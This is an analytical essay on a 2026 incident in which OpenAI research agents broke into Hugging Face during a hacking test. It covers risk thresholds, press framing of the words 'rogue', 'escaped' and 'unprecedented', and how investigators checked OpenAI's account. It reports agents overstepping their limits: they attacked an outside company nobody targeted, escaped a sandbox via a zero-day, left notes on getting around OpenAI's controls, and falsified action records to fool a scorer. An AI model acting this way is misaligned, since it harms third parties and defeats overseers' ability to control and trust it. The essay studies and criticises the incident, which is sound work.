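According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and called it the first model at that level, so the research model that carried out most of the intrusion had not been rated Critical either.

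The July attack arguably met the framework's condition about novel strategies. The framework's examples of novel operations include new zero-days and new ways of controlling an attack remotely. The July agents used several zero-days and passed commands through an unusual variety of public websites, and nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. The best counterargument is that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, given its excessive permissions and shared administrator key. But OpenAI says in its technical report that the incident proved agents can attack "hardened production environments". If that description is right, it seems hard to argue that the attack didn't meet the condition.

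OpenAI's published case for Astra's rating concerns zero-days. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying machine. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control. These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI also summarizes the threshold more loosely than it is written. The formal condition is no human intervention at all, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, told reporters Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". The looser wording led to more caution, since it helped put Astra in the stricter category.

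The rating itself did not stop development. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, and paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before the formal rating, after deciding that its new safeguards were in place. OpenAI sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and decides which safeguards are enough.

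OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI still used both 2025 conditions when it rated Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the end of September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply both to a model that breaks in with leaked passwords and to one that finds zero-days.

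Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, already defines the risk more broadly, as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors or greatly increasing their impact. This definition gives more weight to scale and doesn't mention zero-days, though the word "sophisticated" might still exclude ten thousand logins with leaked keys.

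A threshold based on scale would be harder to test than one based on the ability to break into well-defended software. A laboratory can give a model a hardened browser and see whether it finds a way in. Estimating how much damage the same model could do with ordinary weaknesses would require knowing how common those weaknesses are, for example, how many organisations have left an access key in the code of a public map.

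## How did the press describe the incidents?

Most people learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from news coverage, which changed a great deal between July and September. Reports first described the attacker as an unknown outsider, then as a "rogue" AI that had stolen the answers to a test, and finally as hundreds of agents that were mostly trying to do something else. Journalists made some mistakes of their own, but the most persistent mistake, about the attacker's motive, began with OpenAI.

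### From an unknown attacker to 700 agents

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. Its notice, quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, described the model as "still not known". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* called the breach "one of the first documented cases" of an agent driving a cyberattack. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes days of speculation about an "external AI agent". Readers could reasonably have suspected a criminal or a government.

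On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Three headlines the next day attributed the word "rogue" to the company: Cress's *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (2026) for the BBC, O'Brien's *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and hacked a rival* (2026) in the Los Angeles Times, and Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) in Scientific American. OpenAI's statement calls the models "hyperfocused" and doesn't contain the word "rogue".

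Some reports also left out their sources' qualifications. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that this "might be the first incident of its kind". Tech Digest's *OpenAI chatbot goes rogue and attacks Hugging Face in 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) dropped "might be" from the quotation. Its headline called the agent a chatbot, which could make readers think that the ChatGPT on their phones had carried out the attack.

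Other errors came from OpenAI's choice of words. It called its unnamed model "pre-release", and a rumour spread that the model was GPT-6. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* repeated the rumour. A week later OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in 'Unprecedented' Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing* took this to mean that the team had noticed the activity during the incident, but OpenAI's later technical report dates the discovery to 19 July, six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face.

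Many early reports described a single agent. OpenAI had mentioned at least two models but had not said how many agents took part, and one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. KQED cited Bloomberg's count of three models, while OpenAI's technical report names two. Reporters sometimes published details before OpenAI disclosed them. In late July, three people told Reuters that an agent had left notes on how to get around OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI did not publicly describe such notes until August.

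The largest correction came on 26 August, when OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, chiefly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the usual media account of the motive was wrong. That account had closely followed OpenAI's own statement, however. The correction can also be overstated, because most of the sampled agents also hoped to find solutions or records of other runs.

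The new facts made the story stranger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it would have seemed "too on the nose" as fiction, Platformer reports. Dwarkesh Patel then described three AI "civilizations". Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, had to revise much of his own account. He settled on the term "hive society" because the agents cooperated more intensely than people could but still needed rules, vetoes and ways to settle conflicts. Ingram (2026), in *Yes, we should be very worried about the Hugging Face hack*, also replaced the stolen-answers story he had told a month earlier. After the news in October that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations, the press treated the intrusion as the worst of many incidents.

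### Did the agents go rogue?

Alan Woodward told Scientific American that they did not. In his view, the agent had simply cheated. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the word, provided it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and not that the model developed malicious goals of its own. He also said that breaking into an outside firm was clearly among the methods that were "not okay".

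Hobbhahn and Woodward both spoke before anyone outside OpenAI knew how many agents there were. They disagree more about wording than about the facts, and neither saw malice. Hobbhahn has the better argument because Woodward's description covers the agent's goal but not its method. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible obeys by turning the whole world into paperclips.

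The blog also mentions a narrower definition from the economist Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the agents had misbehaved but not gone rogue. The August findings make this a little less clear because some agents falsified records of their actions, though mostly to fool the scorer.

A journalist who uses the word in Hobbhahn's sense therefore has to explain it, and headlines are too short for that. Many readers will think of a machine that has turned against its makers, and Cameron's report that the agent "ran amok" makes that reading more likely.

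### Did they escape?

OpenAI said in its first statement that the test ran in a "highly isolated environment". But the environment included a service that could reach the internet, and the agents got out through it. Gina Neff, who studies technology and democracy at Cambridge, told the BBC that OpenAI "didn't make a secure enough sandbox". Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that the company should probably have found a way to cut the test off from all outside networks, though he admitted he did not know the details of its setup. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, complained in Common Dreams that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes.

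Readers also can't tell from the word "escaped" whether anyone was watching. OpenAI had recently announced that it would monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that it had not been doing this already. He told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, compares OpenAI to a chemical company whose product has eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), he says that people would demand accountability, rather than admire the chemical, and would want stronger protection against the next spill.

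The word is still fair in this case, because the agents needed a previously unknown flaw to get out. It would be wrong for Anthropic's tests, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. It can also mislead by suggesting that the model copied itself onto the internet. The published accounts describe agents sending commands to outside machines, but not a copy of the model leaving OpenAI. The difference matters because a company can stop agents that depend on its own computers, but a copy running elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

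### Was the attack unprecedented?

The word "unprecedented" came from OpenAI. Cress and ITPro put it in quotation marks, but Perrigo (2026) used it without attribution in his TIME article, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The Los Angeles Times did the same in its full headline.

Independent specialists were divided. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the BBC that the attack was an "impressive feat" but "well within the known capabilities" of current models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, said that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had led it to expect that the best models could do this (Barry's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). Even Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", KQED reports. But Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher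 at Georgetown University, said it showed more autonomy than anyone had seen from a language model in a hacking operation (Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026)).

These judgements are compatible, because Lawrence and Barry were talking about what models can do and Shea-Blymyer about what one had done. Specialists could have expected such an incident even if it was the first on record.

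The Hugging Face intrusion was probably not the first time an AI agent had broken into a real organisation without orders. An OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal in June, apparently without anyone asking it to hack, but OpenAI did not find out until August. In July, the most anyone could safely say was that the Hugging Face intrusion was the first publicly known case of its kind, as Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. It was much larger than the Medicare intrusion, so it may still have been unprecedented in scale.

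### Was the disclosure marketing?

Critics accused OpenAI of marketing, for nearly opposite reasons. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thought the announcement played down the incident. OpenAI's title presented it as something OpenAI and Hugging Face were partnering to address, but Gebru described Hugging Face as having caught someone using bots to exploit its systems, who turned out to be OpenAI. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity specialist, wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, "not my marketing team".

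Others thought OpenAI had exaggerated. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, compared the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 statement that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. In *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as saying that if a company proclaims how dangerous AI is, "investors will hear how powerful it is". Wilkins also criticises the mainstream press for repeating the industry's version.

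Newton's column, published in late July, replies to people on the social network Bluesky who had dismissed the incident. He calls the idea that it was a marketing stunt ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, and the company had failed to notice for days. He gives more weight to the suggestion that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubts the benefit would outweigh the harm of having a model it can't control.

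Newton also answers two other dismissals. One is that agents have no intentions, so any intent comes from the person who wrote the prompt. He replies that a laboratory can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, as in this case. The other is that the model was only imitating the hacker stories and science fiction in its training data. He finds this plausible but irrelevant, because a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care where the model got the idea. He thinks people should worry more if stories about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous.

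Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. His column argues mostly against anonymous users, whose arguments are easier to answer than those of Gebru or Thickstun. He still seems right that nobody staged the attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI did not choose when the news came out.

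OpenAI's statement gives some support to critics who say the company used the incident to promote itself, though it could have done so even if the incident was real. In the statement, OpenAI says that the incident shows what models can now do, and it invites other defenders to apply for access to its advanced models.

### Who checked OpenAI's account?

Other organisations have since confirmed the central facts. Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in from its own records and described what the agents took. JFrog confirmed that the agents had found new flaws in Artifactory, and it released fixes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, established roughly how many agents there were and, with less certainty, their motives. They did not check all of OpenAI's account, because their remit did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned fixes (METR,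 2026).

METR also says that OpenAI set the dates METR could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, objected to this arrangement. He compared it to a plane crash, saying the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the scope of the investigation. Fortune's own questions include why the investigators had no access to the research model that did most of the hacking, and why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs.

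Aircraft manufacturers take part in crash investigations because they know their planes best, but a public agency usually decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. No agency had that role here. METR praised OpenAI for sharing the agents' reasoning and called this an "excellent precedent". That praise is compatible with Wildeford's complaint, because OpenAI allowed more scrutiny than it had to, and another company could refuse to allow any.

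Hugging Face also wanted the agents' records. Before the August reports appeared, eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them.

### How wording can shift the blame

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that describing an AI as acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company. He pointed out that people decided to switch off the safeguards. Gebru similarly complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Talk of alien minds could also deflect criticism, because readers may conclude that nobody could have prevented the attack.

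Describing a model in human terms doesn't have to excuse the company that built it. Wildeford said that the model "wanted to do well on an exam" and, in Fortune (2026), that it had "outsmarted its creators", yet he has been among OpenAI's firmest critics. In the second remark, he wrongly placed the flaw in OpenAI's code, which made OpenAI look responsible for writing it. The flaw was in JFrog's code, and OpenAI's mistake was to rely on a single service to keep the agents in.

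The language of conventional hacking can mislead too. Gebru's "someone using bots" and Hutchins's comparison with felony hacking both suggest that a person chose to attack Hugging Face. No one has produced evidence of that, and Delangue said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent at OpenAI. Cools went beyond the evidence when he said that the AI had followed specific instructions in its prompt, because OpenAI has not published the prompt. Ingram cites the writer Venkatesh Rao's warning that an overly mechanical description can miss the larger point. A reader who hears only about leaked credentials and software flaws might not learn that the agents picked the target themselves.

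All of these are opinions about how readers will react, but a study of AI art provides some experimental evidence. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people about an AI-generated portrait that sold for $432,000. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool made people see it as more human-like and changed how they divided credit and responsibility. This supports the idea that wording affects blame, though people may judge a break-in differently from an artwork.

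### What readers need to know

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) listed questions the company had not answered, including what task it set and how the models got out. OpenAI had answered most of them by the end of August, though Forlini noted that the exact prompt was still missing. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends distinguishing between what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed.

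For readers to judge whether an attack is new, a report needs five facts:

- **The task.** An attack is less surprising from an agent that is taking a hacking test than from one looking for old divorce records.
- **The safeguards that were off.** Without this, readers can't tell whether the product they use might do the same.
- **The weaknesses.** A report should give their class and say whether a fix existed, since "zero-day" alone can make a familiar kind of flaw sound exotic.
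- **The human role.** This includes who chose the target, who set up the test and who responded to alarms.
- **Who verified the account.** Readers should also know who decided what the outsiders could see.

All five fit into a short paragraph:

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off filters that normally block such attacks, but there is no sign that anyone told the agents to attack a real company. The agents used leaked credentials, overly broad permissions and several previously unknown software flaws of familiar kinds. During a test in June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the same internal service and let the test continue. Hugging Face has confirmed the break-in. Outside researchers studied the agents' records, but only for dates set by OpenAI, which has not published the agents' exact instructions.
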